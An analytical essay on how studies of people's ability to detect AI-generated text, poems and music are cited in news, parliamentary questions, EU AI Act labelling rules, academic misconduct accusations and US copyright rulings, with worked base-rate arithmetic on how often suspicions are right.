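In May 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, detection scores became part of the argument over what language models can do. People now cite them in parliamentary questions about music, accusations against students and arguments about copyright, often without the details needed to interpret them.

### GPT-3's news articles

Tom Brown and colleagues included a detection study in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They gave the model the titles and subtitles of 25 stories from the news website Newser and had it write an article of about 200 words for each. About 80 Americans judged a mix of these and the real articles on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Excluding the "I don't know" answers,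 52% of judgments were correct, with an interval from 49% to 54%, compared with 86% for a deliberately bad control model.

The GPT-3 paper's abstract reported that people had difficulty telling the model's news articles from human ones. Its discussion of misuse called the finding "a concerning milestone", so the same 52% detection accuracy served as evidence of both ability and danger. For a time, Wikipedia's article on GPT-3 made a broader claim, that the model's text was so good that it could be hard to tell whether a human had written it.

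Brown and colleagues had good reason to treat detection results as evidence of their model's capability. Software selected the outputs, so they could not pick the best ones by hand, and they ran the same test on smaller versions of the model. Readers' accuracy at telling machine text from human text fell from 76% for the smallest version to 52% for the largest, which is decent evidence that larger models wrote more convincing text. In 2020, machine text also often contained nonsense that gave it away, so readers' failure to detect it suggested that the text was fluent.

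Brown and colleagues found that readers could barely distinguish GPT-3's news articles from human ones, but this didn't suggest that GPT-3 could report news. The model was given only a title and subtitle, so it had to make up the rest, and readers had no way to check the facts. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this. A year later, Clark and colleagues got a similar result for GPT-3 and used it to question whether untrained readers should evaluate such models at all.

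### Headlines about ChatGPT's poems

Porter and Machery's poetry study got much more press coverage. In headlines Davis lists, The Washington Post said that "ChatGPT is a poet", Forbes that "People Can't Tell AI From Shakespeare", and Smithsonian Magazine that readers "Couldn't Tell the Difference".

Smithsonian's wording is the most accurate of the three because it describes what some readers did. Forbes presented the result as a general fact about people. Most participants in the detection experiment read a poet other than Shakespeare, so they never compared ChatGPT with him. Neither experiment tested whether ChatGPT is a poet.

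Reports that people preferred ChatGPT's verse came from a separate experiment, in which participants rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. The researchers used only ten of the 100 poems, five by people and five by ChatGPT. Davis points out that many of the human poems in the collection are difficult, and thinks Longfellow, Kipling or Dorothy Parker might have done better with these readers.

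The journalists can fairly reply that they followed the paper, whose title calls AI poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry. But Porter and Machery put their phrase "more human than human" in scare quotes, and Davis complains that the Post treated it as a serious claim.

### Treating recognisable text as bad text

Some sceptics make the opposite mistake and mark a model down because people or software can recognise its writing. The detection company Originality.ai promotes itself with a line by Ashley Stahl, who wrote in Forbes that ChatGPT "lacks empathy and originality" and that detectors usually recognise its text.

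It makes sense to advise people not to pass off ChatGPT's writing as their own, because they may get caught. But the detectors' success isn't evidence that the writing lacks empathy or originality. A model can overuse a phrase and still give good advice. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test recognised GPT-4o slightly more often than ELIZA, a far simpler program.

Recognizing a work as AI-generated bears on its quality when the feature that gives it away is a fault. If readers identify an AI-written article because it cites a court case that doesn't exist, the invented case is a good reason to think less of the article, and would be just as damaging if a person had made it up. Davis similarly criticizes ChatGPT's poems for their clichés, their narrow range of verse forms and lines such as "I felt the world amass", all of which would be just as weak if nobody could tell who wrote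 them.

### The 97% figure from press release to parliament

The headline of Deezer's November 2025 press release paired the 97% figure with a "clear desire for transparency and fairness for artists". The figure counts everyone who mislabelled at least one of three tracks, but most people who repeated it left that out.

The Star ran the Reuters story under a headline calling AI music "virtually undetectable". DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) followed the figure with "In other words, AI-generated audio is really convincing." Gizmodo's *People Can’t Tell If a Song Is AI-Generated* said AI music would be "inescapable" because people cannot recognize it. The law firm Bird & Bird also cited the figure in *Sound check*, an article on labelling, licensing and royalties.

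Each writer added a premise. O'Brien's listeners guessed that an obviously bad AI song must be a trap, which shows that a song can be hard to classify without being convincing. How far AI music spreads also depends on what streaming services recommend. According to Digital Watch's *Deezer study shows most listeners cannot tell AI music from human tracks*, Deezer keeps fully AI-generated tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Gizmodo's inference is still somewhat plausible, because listeners who don't notice AI songs are unlikely to skip them for being AI.

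Marie-Charlotte Garin, a member of the French National Assembly, then used the figure in *Intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the culture minister about threats to artists and cultural diversity. She stated that nearly 97% of listeners cannot distinguish AI-generated music from human-made music. She also cited the number of new tracks on streaming services and an estimate that AI-generated tracks account for up to 40% of daily uploads on some of them.

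Garin's argument would be nearly as strong without the 97% figure. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to what people play, so AI tracks can reduce musicians' income even if every listener recognises them. A French Sénat mission instead cited Deezer's figures on the amount of AI music and warned that AI could dilute the revenues of "real" artists by up to 8%. That estimate also needs checking, but it is at least about musicians' income.

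Although the figure is weak, the claim behind it may be roughly right, since listeners in *Echoes of Humanity* did no better than guessing on random pairs of songs. Garin could have said that listeners often fail to recognise AI songs without changing the rest of her question.

### What the sellers of detection gain

Deezer has a commercial interest in this result, because its detection technology becomes more valuable as listeners become less able to recognise AI music themselves. Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily* reports that the company applied for two patents on detection technology in December 2024, began labelling AI music in June 2025, and has a detection system that Billboard uses to check songs in its charts. Deezer also says that it can detect "100% AI-generated music" from the most prolific generators. The phrase means music made entirely by AI, but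 it could easily be misread as a claim of 100% accuracy.

Deezer's interest in the findings is a reason to look closely at how it scored the test. That interest doesn't make its figures wrong, and as a streaming service it is well placed to count AI uploads.

Originality.ai has a more direct interest because it sells a text detector. Its article *Can Humans Detect AI-Generated Text?* reviews six studies and concludes that "the answer is no". In one study, 140 college instructors each read a student's essay and one by ChatGPT, and 70% correctly identified ChatGPT's. Guessing would almost never produce a result that high. In another, two retired surgeons correctly classified 65.9% of 22 application statements. The article counts both results as evidence that people struggle to detect AI-generated text, and it recommends using a detector.

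The best defence of the claim that people can't detect AI text is that 70% accuracy isn't good enough to act on. An instructor who is wrong three times in ten shouldn't accuse students on an impression alone. But this only supports the narrower claim that most people need better evidence before they accuse anyone.

### Where Article 50 stands in December 2026

The EU already requires AI-generated content to be labelled by law. *Recital 133* of the AI Act, which explains one of the labelling rules, describes AI content as "increasingly hard for humans to distinguish" from human content, but gives no figure for how accurately people can tell the two apart.

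Article 50 of the Act, which contains the rules, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, confirmed on that day that the grace period had ended. The main duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally:

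| Who must act | What they must do | Does the duty depend on whether people can tell? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | Yes. It lapses if this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | No |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Add a label that people can see or hear | Yes. A deepfake must falsely appear authentic or truthful |
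| Deployers who publish AI text on matters of public interest | Label the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility | No |

A detection study could therefore matter in two of the four cases, but the law differs on whose perception counts. For chatbots, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* bases the test on what would be obvious to an average person who is well informed and observant. For deepfakes, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) rejects the average-person standard and requires deployers to consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the work, including children and older people, who may be easier to mislead.

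An average score for all adults is a poor guide to whether something counts as a deepfake. In Kim and colleagues' study of portraits, older people did much worse than young adults, so an advertiser couldn't safely leave an AI portrait unlabelled just because most young adults had recognised it as AI-generated.

The guidelines also list AI music that resembles the style of existing artists as an example of a creative deepfake, which needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil people's enjoyment of the work. The marking rule doesn't apply to computer code.

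The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, so companies that sign can rely on it to show that they comply. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes an optional EU icon, in three versions, that deployers can use as a label. Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

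People may still see few labels. The legal publication IP STARS points out that the marking rule doesn't require marks that people can perceive, and asks how often people check works with detection tools. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and fraudsters who use cloned voices are unlikely to disclose it.

### Whether labelling needs a detection figure

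Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, argued for the code on marking and labelling AI content without citing any detection score. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling* (2026) reproduces her statement that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read.

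If there is such a right, people have it even when they could work out the answer for themselves. A shopper who can taste the difference between farmed and wild salmon still benefits from a label, because it identifies the fish before the purchase. A listener who wants to support human musicians shouldn't have to study every song for signs of AI. A rejected UK Parliament petition, *Require music services to label AI-generated songs & an “AI-music off” setting*, argued partly on these grounds, asking for labels so that listeners could make informed choices about what they hear, support and share.

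Opponents of mandatory AI labels point to the many other things publishers don't have to disclose, such as a speechwriter's role in a politician's speech or pitch correction in a vocal. Labels can also lower people's opinion of work that is just as good, and readers may stop noticing them if they appear everywhere. Lawmakers therefore need a reason to single out AI, and the usual one is that people would otherwise be misled. If everyone could recognise AI works, labels would protect hardly anyone from deception. The Act is partly consistent with this reasoning, since it doesn't require a chatbot to be identified when it is obviously one.

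I think a labelling law needs some evidence that people make mistakes, unless its supporters rely entirely on the right to know, but it doesn't need evidence that people are guessing. If listeners recognised 80% of AI songs, the other 20% would still mislead them, and a label that costs almost nothing could be worthwhile. This argument is about as strong at 50% accuracy as at 70%, so its supporters gain almost nothing from a figure as extreme as 97%.

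They also need evidence that people care. The Deezer survey is better evidence of this than of whether people can detect AI music. In it, 80% of respondents wanted clear labels on AI music, and 52% felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell it from human music. Those answers don't depend on how Deezer scored the listening test, but they may overstate how much people care, because people often say they want information that they later ignore.

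### How often an accusation would be right

A university that accuses a student of using AI needs to know how often its accusations are correct, which can differ greatly from how often lecturers recognise AI text. In *Do humans identify AI-generated text better than machines?* (2025), Alexandra Fiedler and Jörg Döpke had lecturers judge excerpts from German theses. The lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

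Suppose that students submit 1,000 theses, that AI wrote 100 of them, and that lecturers flag whole theses at the same rates:

- They flag 57 of the 100 AI theses.
- They also flag 36% of the 900 human theses, which is 324.
- Of the 381 students under suspicion, only 57 used AI, or about 15%.

The lecturers are right about roughly one in seven of the students they suspect, which is better than the 10% they would get by flagging theses at random. But the other six are innocent, and the lecturers miss 43 of the AI theses.

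The result depends heavily on how many students use AI:

| Theses written by AI, out of 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 29 | 342 | 8% |
| 100 | 57 | 324 | 15% |
| 300 | 171 | 252 | 40% |
| 500 | 285 | 180 | 61% |

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if AI wrote at least 39% of the theses.

Other studies had similar results. In *DEDICAITE*, readers recognised 58% of ChatGPT's texts and 72% of students' texts. If 100 of 1,000 theses were AI-generated, about 19% of their flags would be right. *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024) tested trainee and experienced teachers on student essays. With the same share of AI work and the rates in Originality.ai's summary of that study, about 13% of the experienced teachers' flags would be right and just under 10% of the trainees', which is about the same as flagging essays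 at random.

Universities can object that a lecturer in an experiment has to choose an answer, while a real lecturer would accuse a student only when almost certain. But Fiedler and Döpke's rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.53. If lecturers with that sensitivity were cautious enough to suspect only 1% of human theses, the bell-curve model implies that they would catch about 4% of the AI ones. If 100 of 1,000 theses were AI-generated, they would flag about four AI theses and nine human ones.

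A second opinion doesn't solve the problem either. If two lecturers made unrelated mistakes and the university acted only when both flagged a thesis, about 22% of its accusations would be right. In practice, two lecturers will often have the same mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like.

Flags are much more reliable when the reader is better at detecting AI text. Annotator 5 in Russell and colleagues' study recognised 93% of AI articles and wrongly suspected 1% of human ones. Given 100 AI theses and 900 human ones, a reader that good would flag about 93 of the AI theses and nine of the human ones, so 91% of the flags would be right. Nine innocent students would still be flagged, and few departments employ a reader that accurate.

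The best defence of lecturers' suspicions is that they can start an inquiry without deciding it. A lecturer can ask to see drafts, check the references or question the student about the thesis. At Fiedler and Döpke's rates, though, the department would have to investigate 381 students to find 57 who used AI. It might do better to question every student briefly about their thesis, which would also treat them equally.

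### Readers who suspect a book

Book buyers also accuse writers of using AI, without any procedure. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers, collected in early 2026. Its author, Victor Dibia, had an AI model score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. About 4.4% of the reviews expressed clear suspicion. The rate was highest for books about generative AI, at 35.1%, but that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening books were second, at 5.7%.

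These figures count suspicions that nobody verified. Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing, which a person could easily have produced. They made a version of the sceptics' mistake by inferring from poor quality that AI was responsible. Others gave better evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or text that looked pasted from ChatGPT. When several reviewers independently find that kind of evidence in the same book, the suspicion is much more likely to be right.

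The thesis arithmetic also applies here. If AI wrote a larger share of the books about generative AI than of the books about gardening, a suspicion about a generative AI book will be right more often, even if the reviewers are equally good judges of both. Dibia couldn't test this because he didn't know how many books in each category AI had written.

Suspicion of AI authorship can reduce an author's sales whether or not it is correct. A book's average rating can hide that suspicion. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

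### Blind preference and market harm

In copyright disputes, authors who object to AI training rely more on whether readers will read AI text instead of human work than on whether readers can identify it. US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". One of the four factors courts weigh is how the copying affects the market for the original work.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon presented their blind comparison of AI and human passages as evidence on this factor. They argue that when a company copies an author's books to train a model, the model can write passages in the author's style that readers like at least as much as a skilled imitator's, so some of those readers will buy AI books instead of the author's.

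The experiment supports the middle of this argument better than its conclusion. Readers chose between free, short passages without seeing the author's name, which is a large part of why people buy a novel by Margaret Atwood. The strongest evidence for the argument is that readers' preferences moved sharply towards the AI after it was fine-tuned on an author's own books, which ties the gain to the copying that authors object to.

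Price may influence which novels people buy more than preference does. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning and running a model at $81 per author. A reader who prefers human novels might still knowingly buy AI ones if they are cheap and plentiful.

Two federal judges in California disagreed about this kind of harm in rulings days apart in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. He didn't think copyright law protected authors from such competition, and held that training on the books was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

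In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria took the harm much more seriously. He reasoned that a model could flood a market with competing works and so reduce sales of the originals, even without copying a sentence from them. He thought AI books would do little damage to sales of Agatha Christie but could prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He still ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had presented no meaningful evidence of this harm. The US Copyright Office had accepted a similar theory of market dilution in a pre-publication report that May. Neither judge's decision depended on whether readers could tell AI writing from human writing.

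Sales records come closer to the evidence that Chhabria wanted. Dibia describes a newer study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran detection software on 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to Amazon sales. Books with substantial AI text sold on a commercial scale and took top-ranking positions from books in which the software found none. But a ranking has a fixed number of places, so one book's rise pushes another down even if total sales grow. A court would also need to know how much money authors lost and whether training on their books caused the loss. None of the AI books included a disclosure that AI had helped write them, so the study can't show how many would have sold with one.

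### Common claims and stronger wording

| Common claim | Strongest wording the evidence allows |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3 could write news as well as a journalist | In 2020, American readers could barely tell GPT-3's short, invented news articles from real ones |
| People can't tell AI poetry from Shakespeare | Mostly occasional readers of poetry did slightly worse than chance at telling GPT-3.5's imitations of ten poets from the real poems |
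| 97% of people can't tell AI music from human music | About 3% of people surveyed correctly labelled all three of the rock tracks they heard |
| People can spot ChatGPT's writing, so it must be a weak model | Some readers recognise the habits of some models, which is little evidence about what those models can do |
| Humans can't detect AI text | Most untrained readers do little better than chance, while some experienced readers have been highly accurate on models from 2024 |
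| AI works need labels because nobody can recognise them | People often mistake AI works for human ones, and most people in one large survey wanted AI music labelled |
| A lecturer's suspicion is good evidence of cheating | If AI wrote one thesis in ten, about 15% of suspicions would be right at the rates Fiedler and Döpke found |
| Amazon's bestsellers are full of AI-written books | Reviewers suspected AI authorship in about 4% of critical reviews of 78 bestsellers, and nobody checked whether they were right |
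| Readers prefer AI books, so AI training harms authors | In a blind test, readers preferred short passages from models trained on an author's books to imitations by writing students and graduates, which makes lost sales plausible but doesn't measure them |
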